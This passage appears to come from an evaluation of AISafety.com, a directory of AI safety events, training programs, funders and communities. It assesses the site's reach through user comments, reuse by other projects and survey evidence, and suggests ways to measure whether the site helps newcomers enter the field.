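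The estimates also miss people who use the team's work without visiting the site. The team's weekly newsletter, *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), came out in each of the five weeks from mid-May to mid-June 2026, and the last four issues in that period announced 21 new events and 17 new training programs. Subscribers can go straight from the email to an application form. The team does not seem to have published its subscriber count, which would be one of the easiest measures of use to report.

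### What users report

The most specific report comes from AI Safety Quest, which offers newcomers guidance calls. Someone from the group commented under *New homepage for AI safety resources* that its advisers share AISafety.com more than any other resource and could structure about a third of their calls as a guided tour of it. AED incubated the group, so it isn't a neutral source, but the comment is better evidence than praise for the design because it describes what advisers repeatedly do.

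Other people also talk about sending the site to someone else. One reader of the launch post, *AISafety.com*, told the team they were "not super likely" to use the site themselves, having already heard of many of the resources, but put the chance of sending it to somebody within a year at 90%. On the EA Forum, a reader of *New homepage for AI safety resources* felt "significantly more comfortable" referring professionals to the site after the redesign. The team asked what had held the reader back before, but the thread has no answer. Another commenter had already used the old site extensively.

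The founders page that Robertson and colleagues announced in 2026 came from the same sort of use. Ryan Kidd was already sending out such links, so the team had good reason to expect that at least one well-connected person would use the page.

Demand for AED's work has not always been so clear. Robertson made a deck of flashcards about the field because he wanted to use Anki, a flashcard program, for something besides languages. He found the idea useful and assumed others would too. The people he told about it were generally not very excited, perhaps because they doubted the quality of shared decks. He responded by putting a lot of time into the design, which may have improved the deck but did not show that many people wanted one.

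Newcomers are the site's main audience, but few of the public comments clearly come from them. The team has tried to reach them with a post on the EA Forum. *Help us design the interface for AISafety.com* asked what people would want from each of nine planned sections, and especially invited answers from those who knew little about AI. However, such people are probably scarce on that forum.

The user research behind the 2025 redesign is more informative because it examined behavior. It found that many regular users knew only one or two pages, which fits Similarweb's estimate of about two pages per visit. This finding suggests that many people treat AISafety.com as, for example, an events calendar or a list of funders rather than a central hub. Users' favorable reaction to the other pages deserves less weight, because people tend to be polite when a website's makers are showing it to them.

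The reader who answered the launch questions wanted the menu at the top of the landing page, more legible text, and a clear statement of who had made the site and why. Another disliked the flashing images in the introductory video. The team improved the top navigation in a redesign eighteen months later, and a commenter praised the change. The team responds to feedback, but most of the feedback is about how the site looks and works, and little of it covers what people did after using the site.

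There are two small exceptions. A reader of the first map's announcement, *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, used the map to find the list of communities and discovered "a lot of really cool things" there. Under the announcement of the second map by Robertson, a user named Tenoke was unsure whether the map was useful but liked the site's donation guide and made a small donation to AI safety because of it. Tenoke had almost missed the link to the recommended fund because it looked like ordinary text. The team replied that links had become harder to notice since it brightened the body text. Tenoke's comment is the only public account here of somebody taking a concrete step because of the site.

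### Reuse by other projects

Other people have built on the lists or pointed to them in their own maps and guides. Five later forum posts, three of which appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, link to *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. They include a collection of maps of interesting fields, a mind map of effective altruism organizations, and a 2025 post about why experienced professionals fail to get high-impact jobs. These links show only that the writers knew of the map and thought it worth mentioning.

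The clearest case of reuse is the interactive AI governance map at aigov.world, announced in March 2024. Its makers presented it as building on the AI safety map and likewise invited corrections through a spreadsheet. Nonlinear paid for both maps, so the idea had not spread far beyond its original funder. Robertson later offered to share the AI safety map's code with anyone who wanted to make a similar map for effective altruism as a whole.

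*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, another funding guide, refers readers to AISafety.com's funders page and newsletter. This is a good sign, since its writers had looked closely at the same funders and could have left out a rival list. Failure First lists the map in its own directory of organizations, under the entry *AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)*, last checked on March 22, 2026. It includes the map to track its directory's coverage, and notes that AISafety.com does not do safety research or governance work. The entry records the project's funding as unknown, although the team names its funder on *About us*.

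No study clearly uses the listings as its main data. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted 45 organizations doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, with the equivalent of 489 full-time staff. AISafety.com could help with counting organizations but not staff, because its cards do not show staff sizes. A researcher could use the map to check for missing organizations but would have to collect nearly everything else independently.

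### Whether a directory changes who enters the field

One reader of the 2023 map argued that people undervalue "coordination" work of this kind compared with training, and wanted more curation, synthesis and prioritization. There is good reason to think so, because every course and funder benefits when newcomers find the right program, but none gains enough to maintain a list for the whole field. A course can also show donors its graduates, while the people who run a directory usually never learn what happened to those it helped.

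Some older evidence supports the need for such a list. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examined AI Safety Support's early 2021 survey of people interested in the field. It found that academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships. AISafety.com now covers most of these. Linda, a former AI Safety Support staff member, commented that a substantial share of respondents had wanted help that, unknown to them, already existed. She remembered the share only as somewhere between 20% and 70%.

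Even 20% would be a lot of people lacking only information. But the figure is from rough memory, and she estimates that about half of the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The survey also took place before AED launched its communities directory or the map. It supports the team's diagnosis of the problem in 2021, but it can't show whether the site has since reduced that problem.

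The main reason to doubt that the directory makes a difference is that people who look for one are already motivated. Many would find BlueDot Impact or MATS through a search engine, a friend or LessWrong, and apply anyway. A directory is also unlikely to reach people who have never heard of the subject. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* cites Vael Gates's interviews with close to 100 AI researchers about AI safety, in which only 39% had heard of AI alignment.

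There may also be too few places for the people who apply. The Centre for the Governance of AI reported 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship. Sending more people to a program like that mostly adds rejections, unless some of them are better suited than those it would otherwise have accepted. The team's own view that the field has too few organizations is consistent with this, and the founders page addresses that shortage more directly than another list of training programs would.

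The site is most likely to make a difference for small programs with short application periods. The June 5, 2026 newsletter, for example, announced an online course on superintelligence whose enrollment closed two days later, and one on cooperative AI with a deadline a week away. Someone who browses the forums occasionally could easily have missed both. A well-known program such as MATS, which the newsletter also covers, probably gains much less from a listing.

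Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the site. The 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to an outside judgment, but SFF published the amount without assessing what the site had achieved. On Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding page for the sister site AISafety.info, Rachel Weinberg asked how many unique visitors the site had, how long they stayed, what kinds of people they were and how the site helped them. The same questions apply to AISafety.com, and the last is the hardest to answer from web traffic.

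A useful study would follow visitors into courses, jobs or grants. The team could start by counting clicks on each listing, then ask a few listed programs to include AISafety.com as an option when they ask applicants how they heard about the program. Applicants who chose it would also be asked whether they would have found the program anyway. Since people who got in are easier to reach than those who gave up, the team would also have to survey ordinary visitors and contact them again some months later.
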